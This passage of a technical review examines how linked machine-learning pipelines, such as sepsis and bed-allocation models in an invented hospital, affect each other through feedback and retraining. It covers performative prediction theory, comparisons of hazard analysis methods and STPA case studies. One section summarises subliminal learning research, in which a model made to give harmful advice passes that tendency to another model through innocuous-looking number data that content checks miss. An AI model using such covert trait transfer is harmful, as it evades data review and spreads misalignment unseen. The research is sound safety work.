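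A bigger obstacle is that we can seldom guarantee a model's behaviour outright. If the pair of promises has a 99% chance of surviving each hour, it has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 hours in a row. The theorem covers promises that always hold and gives no comparable assurance for those that nearly always do. Even for exact programs, splitting a proof adds work, and Lamport's *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* discusses when it is worthwhile.

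Numerical guarantees must also be at least as tight as the assumptions that rely on them. Suppose the sepsis team can keep its error within 5 points if the bed-allocation error stays within 5, but the bed-allocation team can guarantee only 6. The sepsis team's assumption is then unsupported, so its own guarantee no longer follows. Whether the teams can find compatible bounds depends on how much an error grows or shrinks as it passes from one system to the other.

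### Errors that travel round a loop

The loop gain is the factor by which an error changes in one trip round a loop. Suppose an error in the sepsis scores produces an error half as large in bed placement, and 0.6 of that returns to the sepsis scores through the records. The loop gain is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An error of 1 point returns as 0.3 points, then as 0.09, and so on. The original error and all its returns add up to 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 points. The error from a lasting fault that adds 1 point in every cycle would therefore level off at about 1.43 points.

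If the factors are 1.2 and 0.9, the gain is 1.08, and each return is 8% larger than the last.

| Trips round the loop | Returning error, gain 0.3 | Total so far, gain 0.3 | Returning error, gain 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 1.417 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 0.00002 | 1.429 | 2.00 |

Only the product of the two factors determines whether the loop is harmless. In the second case, one factor is below 1, so a team that measured only that link might find that it shrinks errors and conclude that the whole loop is harmless.

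Loop gain also helps reviewers judge when they can safely leave a loop out. A gain of 0.05 makes the full error about 5% larger than the error without the loop, which most reviewers could accept if they recorded it, but a gain of 0.9 makes it ten times as large. Small mistakes in measuring the gain also matter much more when it is near 1. If the true gain could be between 0.85 and 0.95, the full error could be about 7 to 20 times the error without the loop.

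The formula assumes that the factors stay the same and that doubling an error doubles its effect. In a hospital, however, a score just below the alert threshold may have no effect, while one just above it may change the whole course of treatment. Errors also can't grow indefinitely, since a risk score can't exceed 100%. A gain above 1 therefore means that a small error grows at first, but the formula doesn't give its final size.

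Some links also reverse an error. If a score that is too high leads to more treatment, which then lowers the score after retraining, the gain is negative. With a gain of −0.3, the error settles at 0.77 of its original size. With a gain of −1.08, the scores swing between too high and too low, and each swing is larger than the one before.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out a version of this condition for models that are retrained. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as the low survival estimate did when it kept transplant patients from getting ECMO.

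Their question is whether repeated retraining settles down. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use brings about gives the same model again. To find out when retraining reaches such a model, they use three quantities:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the data.** If someone changes the model's parameters by a distance of 1, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. They measure the movement with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that the data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
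- **β, the smoothness of the loss.** The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and its gradient is the direction and strength with which it pushes the parameters during training. If a data point or the parameters move by 1, the gradient changes by at most β.
- **γ, the strong convexity of the loss.** This measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. With a large γ, a shift in the data moves the best parameters only a little.

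Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The condition is equivalent to εβ / γ < 1, where εβ / γ acts as the loop gain. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this factor. With ε = 0.3, β = 2 and γ = 1, the factor is 0.6, and ten retrainings bring the distance below 1% of its starting value. With the same β and γ, convergence is no longer guaranteed if ε is 0.5 or more.

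One of their examples produces the same factor of 1.43 as the loop above. A coin's chance of heads depends partly on a feature of the coin and partly on the prediction. With suitable numbers, the model's parameter after each retraining is 0.1 plus 0.3 times its previous value. Training on coins that no prediction has influenced gives 0.1. Successive retrainings give 0.13, 0.139 and 0.1417, and the sequence settles at 0.1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.143, which is 1.43 times the initial value.

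The parameter with the lowest average loss in this example is different again, at 0.25. A model with that value predicts more extreme probabilities, which pushes the coins towards more extreme behaviour and so makes them easier to predict. Low loss on data that a model has helped to produce can therefore reflect the model's influence on that data as well as its accuracy.

Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models lie close together when the data are not very sensitive, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the worst possible one. In this case, ε lies between γ / (2β) and γ / β, where retraining is sure to converge. The figures above fall within that range, since ε is 0.3 and the limits are 0.25 and 0.5. Safety reviewers who established convergence would still have to examine the model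 that retraining converged to.

According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails. In the simplest example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower, so successive versions of the model alternate between predicting 1 and 0 indefinitely. Label inversion, in which successful treatment removes sepsis from the records, could have the same effect in an extreme case. If treatment after a high score always worked, versions of the sepsis model that gave high scores would alternate with versions that gave low ones.

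Real training sets are also limited in size. For these, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stable model, and under the stricter condition ε < γ / (2β). The number of records that suffices for their proof rises steeply with the number of variables in each record. With ten variables, halving the tolerated distance from the stable model multiplies the number of records by about 1,000. A hospital might manage with fewer, but the theorem would not cover that case.

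*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the result to data that depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is closer to how a hospital ward works, since nurses see only the scores. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on data from both earlier and latest model versions can converge in cases where the usual method has no guarantee. Using the last two versions multiplies the relevant factor by about 0.87, so a factor of 1.1 becomes 0.95. Hospitals that keep several years of records may already train on such a mixture.

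### Several models that retrain together

The two hospital pipelines need a theory that covers more than one model. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) credit Narang and colleagues with setting out the problem of several learners in 2023, with a condition that combines all the influences into one number. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) belongs to the same line of work. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, it reaches a condition of this kind without using the earth mover's distance.

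Mahrous and Di Pietro keep a separate number for each pair of models. They arrange the numbers in a table called the reflexivity matrix, Γ, with the entries

Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / μᵢ.

Here aᵢⱼ is the most that a change of 1 in model *j* can alter model *i*'s training gradient, and μᵢ is the strong convexity of model *i*'s loss, the counterpart of γ. The entry therefore limits how far a change in model *j* can move the next version of model *i*. Models that all retrain at the same time converge to a single stable combination if the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the matrix multiplies errors in the long run. With one model, the condition reduces to a single ratio being below 1, as in the 2020 theorem.

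For the hospital, the entries might look like this:

| | Effect on the next sepsis model | Effect on the next bed-allocation model |
|---|---|---|
| A change of 1 in the sepsis model | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A change of 1 in the bed-allocation model | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sepsis team tests what happens when it retrains its model while the other stays fixed. Its factor is 0.6, so errors die out. The bed-allocation team does the same and gets 0.5. Both reviews correctly report convergence for the situation they tested. But if both models are off by 1 and both retrain, each next version can be off by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The spectral radius is 1.1, so if the effects are as large as the limits allow, the errors grow by 10% with every retraining and double within eight. No single entry in the table shows this growth, and neither team could have found it by analysing only its own model more carefully.

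Keeping the pairs separate also avoids false alarms. Suppose four models form a ring, and each affects only the next, by a factor of 0.6. In the simple setting where Mahrous and Di Pietro compare the two conditions, the combined number is 0.6 × √4 = 1.2, which does not guarantee convergence. The spectral radius is 0.6, so the ring does converge. A hospital that knew which models affected which could therefore justify a narrower review.

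A system with a spectral radius above 1 will not necessarily fail, because the entries are upper limits and the real effects may be smaller. But Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no general guarantee can exist above 1, by constructing systems just over the threshold in which any learner does badly for a time. These learners must work out which of two hidden states the world is in, from observations so noisy that the two states look almost the same. The nearer the system is to the threshold, the longer this takes and the further apart the right answers for the two states lie. A single learner that saw everyone's data would face the same difficulty, so in these constructed cases the teams could not solve the problem by sharing their records.

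Even when the spectral radius is below 1, patients may come to harm before the models settle. Suppose each hospital model has a factor of 0.5 on itself, and the bed-allocation model affects the sepsis model with a factor of 4, while the sepsis model has no effect on the bed-allocation model. The spectral radius is 0.5, but a bed-allocation error of 1 becomes a sepsis error of 4 after the first retraining, 4 after the second, and 3 after the third. The theorem correctly guarantees that the models approach an equilibrium, but if the teams retrain twice a year, the sepsis scores would be far off for well over a year.

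Other results describe how several interacting models behave over time. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) analyses two banks that choose their loan thresholds and interest rates while customers choose between the banks. Depending on the numbers, the banks settle on the same strategy, on different ones, or on a random mixture. Someone reviewing one bank's model could not predict which outcome would occur without knowing about the other bank. Mahrous and Di Pietro also cite a 2023 proof by Piliouras and Yu that models which update too aggressively can pass from stability into chaos and never settle.

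*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses weaker assumptions instead, and covers cases such as several navigation apps whose recommendations jointly determine the traffic. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro's summary, the result requires only that losses are bounded and that each model's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, with no assumption about how smoothly the data respond to the models. The conclusion is also weaker, because approximate stability holds for a random mixture of all the versions deployed so far, and a hospital runs only the latest one.

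Teams can make a pair of pipelines safer to review separately by shrinking the entries of the matrix. If a team adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, the next version of its model responds less to every change in the data. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that a penalty of strength λ replaces μᵢ with μᵢ + λ. In the first hospital example, if μ is 1 for both models, a penalty of 0.2 divides every entry by 1.2 and lowers the spectral radius from 1.1 to about 0.92. But the models also adapt more slowly when the patients really change, and they settle at a different equilibrium, which may be better or worse for patients.

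These conditions depend on quantities that nobody can observe directly. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) develops statistical methods for estimating the equilibria of several learners and the uncertainty of those estimates. Estimating the entries of Γ is a different problem because each entry depends on what one model would have learned if another had been different. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this a problem of causal identification and leave it to future work. The hospital could start by changing one model at a time and comparing wards. If both teams released new versions in the week that flu season began, the records alone would not be enough to separate the effects of each model and the flu on the sepsis scores.

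## Experiments on hazard analysis methods and on linked models

Researchers have compared hazard analysis methods on train doors, brakes and aircraft equipment to see whether the way analysts divide a system affects what they find. Others have simulated hospitals in which prediction models change the records that later models learn from. The comparisons of methods are small, and much of the evidence on linked models comes from simulations.

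### Three methods in a classroom

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that much of the published support for STPA comes from people who helped develop it. The paper describes an STPA of an unmanned Japanese cargo spacecraft that found every cause in the existing fault tree analysis and others besides. Another STPA, of an air-traffic procedure, led to 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. Both concerned real systems, but the STPA analysts started after others had finished, and no fault tree team seems to have had the same chance to improve on a finished STPA.

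In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA under more equal conditions. They randomly assigned 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method each time, so the three groups together applied every method to every system once. The students had two hours of training in a method and then two hours to apply it. At the end, each group merged its members' findings into one list of software safety requirements.

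| Average result | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant for every pair of methods. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two, but the extra time seems to have been worthwhile, since STPA took about a third longer than fault trees and its share was almost twice as large.

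Each group of seven handed in one joint list, so these averages rest on only three lists per method. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, and the task of writing software requirements suits STPA because its analysts already turn every unsafe control action into a constraint.

The measures have problems too. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from one method by the total from all three. The three average shares add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that they counted a requirement again each time another group found it, unless no two groups ever found the same one. A requirement that all three groups missed doesn't count against any of them, and a trivial requirement counts as much as one that prevents a crash.

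The types of requirement may also favour STPA, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took them partly from a classification by Nancy Leveson, who developed the method. Three people from a Stuttgart research group tried out the experiment beforehand, and one of them was developing software for STPA. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a replication by people with no connection to the method would be more useful than a larger version of the same experiment.

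All the groups received the same description of each system, so the experiment compared ways of dividing a system whose outer boundary someone else had already set.

### The same logic, cut up by component

A fairer test of dividing an analysis would keep its logic the same and change only how analysts divide it. *Experimental comparison of two safety analysis methods and its replication* (Jung, Höfig and colleagues, 2013) came close to this by comparing ordinary fault trees with component fault trees, in which every component has its own small tree with marked inputs and outputs. Engineers connect these trees in the same way as the components. If they replace a pump, they should be able to replace its tree and leave the others unchanged.

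Seven academic staff working towards doctorates took part in the first experiment, and 11 industry specialists took part in the second. All used both methods on avionics modelling tasks. The number of correct solutions did not differ significantly between the methods, but participants rated component fault trees higher for consistency, clarity and ease of maintenance.

Jung and colleagues had 18 participants, too few to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy between the two methods. Ease of maintenance could still be a good reason to divide a tree by component when one component is a model that changes every few months. However, participants only had to model faults described in the tasks, which is easier than noticing that a component is missing from the diagram.

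### Similar totals, different hazards

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman had analysed the system with STPA for an earlier paper. Beer, who had long experience in industry, then applied FMEA to the same documents without looking at Sulaman's results. Sulaman found 22 hazards with STPA, and Beer found 21 with FMEA.

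The two lists had surprisingly little in common. When Sulaman and Beer matched them, they got 30 distinct hazards, of which both methods had found only 11. (Their text gives 13 shared hazards, but two of the STPA hazards each correspond to a pair of FMEA entries.) Many of the others were serious:

| | Found only with STPA | Found only with FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 11 | 8 |
| Hazards with the analyst's highest severity rating | 7 | 5 |
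| Example | The controller gets wrong information about the object ahead | The switch from automatic to manual braking fails |

A company that used only one of the methods would have missed at least five hazards that an analyst considered potentially catastrophic, and the total number of hazards does not show this.

The matching involved some debatable judgements. "Erroneous radar and camera" from the FMEA and "incorrect input from object detection system" from the STPA count as two different hazards, although the radar and the camera are the object detection system. But the match between a missing signal to apply the brakes and frequent restarts of the whole system seems generous. Other analysts could have matched the same lists differently and reported a different amount of overlap.

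The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Sulaman found 11 of the 19 distinct hazards on Beer's list, or 58%. If his 22 hazards were the same share of all the hazards in the system, the total would be about 38. The two analysts found 30 between them, so both would have missed about eight. This estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, but both analysts will tend to find the easy ones, so the real number of missed hazards is probably higher.

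The severity ratings also depended on assumptions. Sulaman rated a missing collision warning as negligible because the automatic brakes would stop the car, assuming everything else worked. Expecting the monitored unit to catch a late sepsis alert requires a similar assumption.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. They may be right, but each method had only one analyst, and Beer might have produced a different list from Sulaman's even if both had used STPA.

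### The analyst as well as the method

Other experiments suggest that results depend heavily on who does the analysis. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* compared an expert analysis with the results of two groups of participants who applied Net-HARMS, a method for finding risks across a whole network of tasks. Individual participants' results matched the expert analysis poorly, but pooling them improved the match significantly. When the same people repeat an STPA, their two sets of results show only weak to moderate agreement.

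In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme had four analysts each assess the same hypothetical system with a different method, including STPA and Net-HARMS. They compared each result with a benchmark analysis to count both hits and false alarms. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's measures did not count false alarms. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the best overall score. But because only one analyst used each method, STPA's lead could be due to the analyst rather than the method.

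For the hospital, these results support adding a second analyst at least as strongly as adding a second method. A sepsis team with a spare week could ask someone from the bed-allocation team to repeat its STPA independently. That person would also know things about bed placement that no method provides.

Better evidence on whether teams find the important hazards would require a list of known hazards, ranked by severity before the analysis starts. Researchers could then report that a team found, for example, 9 of the 10 most serious hazards and 5 of the 20 least serious. None of these comparisons has results in that form.

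### Two clinical models in one hospital

Vaid and colleagues, who named label inversion, also simulated how much damage it could do. Their 2023 study used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Simulated clinicians received predictions of death or acute kidney injury and sometimes acted on them. When treatment worked, the bad outcome disappeared from the records. The researchers varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how often treatment succeeded.

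| Situation | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A mortality model retrains once on records that its own use has changed | It loses 9% to 39% of specificity |
| A hospital builds a mortality model after it has started to use a kidney injury model | The new model loses 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Both models are in use at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly does not flag. Vaid and colleagues kept sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, at 90%, so a decline in performance appears as extra false alarms. If 900 of 1,000 patients would survive, a model with 80% specificity wrongly flags 180 of them, while one with 60% specificity flags 360, giving nurses twice as many unnecessary alerts.

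The last two rows of the table matter most for a review boundary. In the second row, another team's model has changed the mortality team's training data before the mortality team has released anything. In the third, the loss can occur without either team changing its software. If each team tested its model only on records from before either model came into use, neither would see the loss.

The ranges are wide because the results depend on how clinicians behave and how well treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive care data. It shows that one clinical model can degrade another under plausible conditions, but the size of the effect in a particular hospital could fall anywhere within these ranges or outside them.

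### When lower accuracy is good news

A model's measured accuracy can fall without the model becoming worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation with a published model based on health records. The researchers assumed that clinicians treated some of the flagged patients who had gone untreated in the original data, and that some of these treatments prevented the bad outcome. They then scored the same predictions against the new outcomes.

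Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If clinicians treat half of them and the treatment works half the time, it prevents 60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 deteriorations. The records then show 45 deteriorations among the 100. The model seems less accurate, although its predictions are the same and 15 patients are better off.

In the simulation, measured accuracy fell steeply as treatment became more frequent and more effective. A hospital that mistook this for a real decline might retrain the model or withdraw it. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, the mortality model lost up to 39% of its specificity after retraining, so retraining could make the hospital's model less accurate.

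Retraining can also be the right decision. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017, then replayed the years 2018 to 2023. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen patient who was admitted higher than one who was not. Without retraining, the model averaged 0.875. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining every three months made no further difference. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

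In this replay, patients and hospital practice changed over the years, but the simulation doesn't seem to have included any effect of the model on its own data. That probably explains why the results differ from those of Vaid and colleagues. Retraining helps a model keep up with changes it didn't cause, but can harm it when the change results from its own success. A sepsis team that sees its model's accuracy fall therefore has to find the cause, which may be outside its pipeline, before it chooses a remedy.

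The problem already affects real systems. Scotland's health service uses a model called SPARRA to predict emergency admissions, and family doctors can see its scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* points out that doctors may act on the scores from version 3, which could distort the data used to develop version 4. A review comparing the two versions on recent records would use data that version 3 had helped to shape.

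Vaid and colleagues found no updating strategy that worked in every situation. They suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* also emphasises the need to track patients affected by predictions. In the invented hospital, the record store could have one field for each alert and another for the staff's response. The bed-allocation team could then at least separate patients who were never at much risk from patients who did well after an alert. The team would still need a statistical estimate or a trial to assess what would have happened without the alert.

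### Errors that retraining adds

Label inversion removes true cases from the records, while other loops add false ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes loops in which a decision changes the outcome from loops in which it changes the training data, and notes that a pipeline can have several kinds at once.

George Adam and colleagues have studied this kind of feedback in healthcare. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites two of their papers, one from 2020 on how feedback between clinical models and future data degrades the models, and one from 2022 on how errors grow when developers update deployed models. This can happen when a sepsis model wrongly flags a patient and a busy doctor trusts the alert and records sepsis. The next version of the model then learns from a false case.

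The two kinds of error can cancel out in the overall sepsis rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would normally develop sepsis. Early treatment prevents ten of these cases, and doctors who trust the alerts record sepsis in ten patients who don't have it. The store still contains 100 cases, so a check of the overall rate finds nothing unusual. But 20 patients have different labels than they would have had without the model, and the next version learns from all of them.

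*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested how errors accumulate outside medicine, in image classification, visual role-labelling and language modelling. In these experiments, a model's past outputs became part of its later training data. Retraining could make a model more useful while amplifying its biases, so a team that tracked only usefulness would have approved each new version.

The amount of amplification depended on how the model chose its outputs. Suppose 60% of unclear photographs of cooks show women. A model that always picks the likelier answer labels all of them as women. If half of the next training set comes from that model, the share labeled as women rises from 60% to 80%. A model that answers "woman" 60% of the time leaves the share at 60%. *Data Feedback Loops* reports that models that behave more like the second one are often more stable under feedback and better calibrated, meaning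 that their outputs match the real frequencies. Hospitals can't use this remedy directly, because a sepsis alert shouldn't depend on a random draw. The finding does suggest checking calibration after each retraining, provided the check accounts for patients whom the alerts helped.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the examples so far, anyone who looked up a patient's full history could in principle have found the mistake or the missing outcome. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, a link between models that nobody could see by reading the data.

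*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up:

1. The researchers give a language model, the teacher, a trait by means of an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats".
2. The teacher performs an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence 845, 778, 982. Its answers don't mention the trait.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's answers. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data.
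4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes acquires the trait. It may answer "cat" and even start its reply with "Purrfect!" In one of Cloud and colleagues' tests, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to over 60% after the student trained on numbers from a teacher that liked owls. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open-weight model. Schrodi and colleagues then found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

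Besides teachers with harmless animal preferences, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher whose training had made it give harmful advice. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the rest still gave more harmful answers than students that had learned from ordinary teachers.

Transfer generally failed when the teacher and the student came from different base models, the general-purpose models that developers fine-tune. It also failed when the researchers put the teacher's numbers in the student's prompt without training on them. These failures are evidence against a hidden message in the numbers, since other models should have been able to read it too. Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the shared starting point. They prove that if the two models start with the same parameters, a sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's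 outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

Subliminal learning may also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, and this makes the explanation hard to test on the GPT models. However, Cloud and colleagues saw a similar transfer in a small network trained without LoRA to recognise handwritten digits, so the explanation may hold for language models without covering every case.

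### What an interface check would need to inspect

A typical interface check of the data's contents might confirm that every value is a number between 0 and 999, that no field is empty, and that no forbidden words appear. All of the teacher's number sequences could pass such a check, because no one could point to a single record that contains the trait. Stricter content limits wouldn't necessarily help.

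To judge whether the data are risky, the receiving team needs to know whether a model produced them, which base model that model came from, what traits it had, and how the team's own model will learn from them. A usable interface assumption might be "no text in this training set comes from a model that shares a base model with ours, unless we have reviewed that model". A supplier can declare this and an auditor can check it against training logs, but neither can confirm it from the data alone.

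The experiments don't imply that every shared file carries hidden traits. The sepsis and bed-allocation models are not language models, and they learn mainly from patient measurements rather than from each other's outputs. The result would be directly relevant if the hospital later used a language model to write discharge summaries and fine-tuned another version of the same model on them. Reviewers would then have to examine the model that wrote the summaries as well as read a sample of them.

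A content check would also miss label inversion, because the records are complete and true. To catch it, the check would need information that an alert had gone out.

### A direct test of the boundary

No published experiment appears to have directly tested boundary choices on linked AI pipelines. The comparisons of hazard analysis methods gave real reviewers a fixed system without linked learning models, and the simulations of linked clinical models did not include reviewers.

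The two designs could be combined. Researchers could simulate a hospital with two linked pipelines and plant known faults, some inside one pipeline and some that do harm only through the link. They would rank the faults by severity in advance. They could randomly assign review teams to examine one pipeline, both pipelines, or both pipelines together with the laboratory and the wards. All teams would use the same method and number of hours. Each boundary would need several teams, because analysts differ so much.

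The fixed number of hours would be essential because teams with the wider boundary would then have less time for each pipeline. They should find more of the faults in the link, but they might miss a serious programming error that a narrower review would have caught. Without such an experiment, nobody knows how large that trade-off is, or at what point widening a review loses more serious findings than it adds.

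## Case studies of hazard analysis applied to AI systems

Case studies can't measure that trade-off, because analysts usually examine a system once, with one set of boundaries. They do show where analysts draw boundaries when none are set in advance, and what the analysts find or miss as a result.

### Three systems with three boundaries each

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems and turned the experience into a guideline called PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. They published it in 2024 and have since revised it. The three systems are:

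- a linear regression model that a Dutch hospital is developing to predict sepsis in premature babies. It runs in "shadow mode", which means that clinicians don't act on its predictions.
- an algorithm under development in Canada that learns by trial and error how much insulin a patient needs, and sets the doses in an artificial pancreas without asking anyone.
- text-to-image models that filmmakers use to sketch storyboards for their clients.

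The team drew three boundaries for each system and a control diagram for each boundary, nine diagrams in all. The table gives the number of unsafe control actions where the team reports a total.

| System | Preparing or designing | Building or running | Using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis prediction | Collecting and processing data: 9 | Developing and evaluating the model: 12 | Clinical use: 12 |
| Insulin dosing | Designing the algorithm | Running it in an artificial pancreas: 17 | Prescribing the device and caring for the patient |
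| Storyboarding | Processing training data: 22 | Combining the model with safety filters: 16 | Making a video for a client: 9 |

### How the team chose the boundaries

In PHASE, analysts choose a boundary based on what the designers can control (as in standard STPA), how much information the analysts have about each part, and the purpose of the analysis, including any regulation or policy behind it.

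The team drew boundaries around processes instead of models because of the control criterion. Developers choose the data, the type of model and the measures of success, but they told the team that they had little insight into or control over what a model learns internally. A boundary around the model alone would therefore contain something nobody can adjust directly and leave out most of the decisions that shape it.

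The team also considered control when setting the scope for a text-to-image demo, which people can use for almost anything. "Use of the text-to-image demo" was too vague to tell whether anyone could prevent a given hazard, so the team narrowed the scope to making and publishing one storyboard, where someone writes the prompts, someone sets the filters and someone decides whether to publish.

The information criterion is practical, because analysts can't examine what nobody will disclose, but it is also risky. For storyboarding, the team chose the stages with the most public information. Its analysis of training data starts when engineers select existing datasets, so it doesn't cover data collection. For the processing steps, the team relied on the published description of the data behind one model, Parti. But if a secretive company supplied the invented hospital's bed-allocation model, this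 criterion would favour leaving the model out, even though the lack of information is itself a reason for concern. Analysts who exclude a part for lack of information should at least record that reason, so that readers don't assume the part is harmless.

The purpose of an analysis also affects which people fall within its scope. A privacy review of the Dutch system would need to include the people who anonymise the records, while a review of late treatment could probably leave them out.

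### What each boundary revealed

In the insulin case, all 17 unsafe control actions for the running device concern too much or too little insulin, and none relates directly to a social or ethical risk. When the team extended the analysis to patient care and the design work, it found hazards that a manufacturer examining only the running device would have missed. In patient care, physicians could prescribe the device to unsuitable patients or withhold it from patients who would benefit, and caregivers could misread its alerts. In the design work, the simulated training environment could leave out some groups of patients.

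The storyboarding case comes from *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), an earlier study that Rismani also led. Its analysis of training data uncovered many problems between teams. For example, the responsible-AI team might be too busy to deliver its filtering requirements on time, so the product team goes ahead with old filters. The researchers also describe the effect of English-word filters on how language changes, a hazard they believe was new.

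At the next stage, the product contains at least three models: one that screens the prompt, one that makes the image and one that screens the image. The analysts found that the product team received no feedback from the model that screens images, and that engineers might reuse a filter threshold tuned for a different product. Testing any of the models alone would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

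The 2023 study applied FMEA at the same three stages, and both FMEA and STPA uncovered social and ethical risks although neither was designed to look for them. Rismani and colleagues later judged STPA more structured and better at capturing causes in the surrounding context, such as how a company organises its development work. They built PHASE on STPA, so their judgement is not neutral. The study provides better evidence of how long the analysis takes. The lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on the STPA for each stage, in addition to the interviews and workshop that supplied the information. Analysing an extra boundary therefore takes about a day and a half of one analyst's time, which is little compared with the effort of building such a product.

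### Effects that cross a boundary

Rismani and colleagues argue that a system can be split into three analyses without hiding the hazards that arise between them, because shared control actions and feedback connect the boundaries. In their view, analysts can still see interactions across the boundaries and trace a hazard in one analysis to a loss in another.

The insulin case gives this claim some support. One loss scenario for the running device is a badly designed reward function, the formula that sets the algorithm's goals. The analysis of the design work includes specifying that function among the developer's control actions. Someone with both documents could trace a wrong dose back to the developer's decision, much as FMEA teams connect their worksheets by matching one team's effect to another's failure mode.

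But the team analysed each boundary separately and describes the links between them only in general terms. In the sepsis case, it uses the same five losses for all three boundaries and connects every hazard directly to them. The table of hazards therefore links a mislabelled training set to a baby's death without the steps in between, which might be:

1. The data team labels some babies with sepsis as healthy.
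2. The model learns to give low scores to babies with the same signs.
3. The alert comes late or not at all.
4. The physician orders a blood test too late.

Each step in this chain resembles an entry in one of the three analyses, so a reader can assemble the chain afterwards, which is easier than discovering one that nobody expected.

Data links cause a more basic problem because PHASE separates control actions from inputs and outputs, which do not constrain behaviour. The training set is an output of the first sepsis boundary and an input to the second. It is neither a control action nor feedback, so the claim, taken literally, doesn't cover the main connection between the two. Analysts may still catch a data fault when they write loss scenarios, because PHASE includes examining exchanges between parts. However, they write those scenarios to explain unsafe control actions, and two pipelines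 that share a record store may exchange no control actions.

The sepsis case also shows how a feedback loop could start. One of its hazards is a training set with features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. A model trained on them could learn to detect the physician's suspicion instead of the illness. Once clinicians start using the alerts, the alerts will also lead them to suspect sepsis, which will add more of these features to the records. The hazards the team lists for clinical use are a misunderstood prediction, a wrong diagnosis that leads to antibiotics, and a late diagnosis. None concerns the records that later models will learn from. This omission is understandable for a system in shadow mode, but it means the case doesn't test whether separate analyses would catch the loop.

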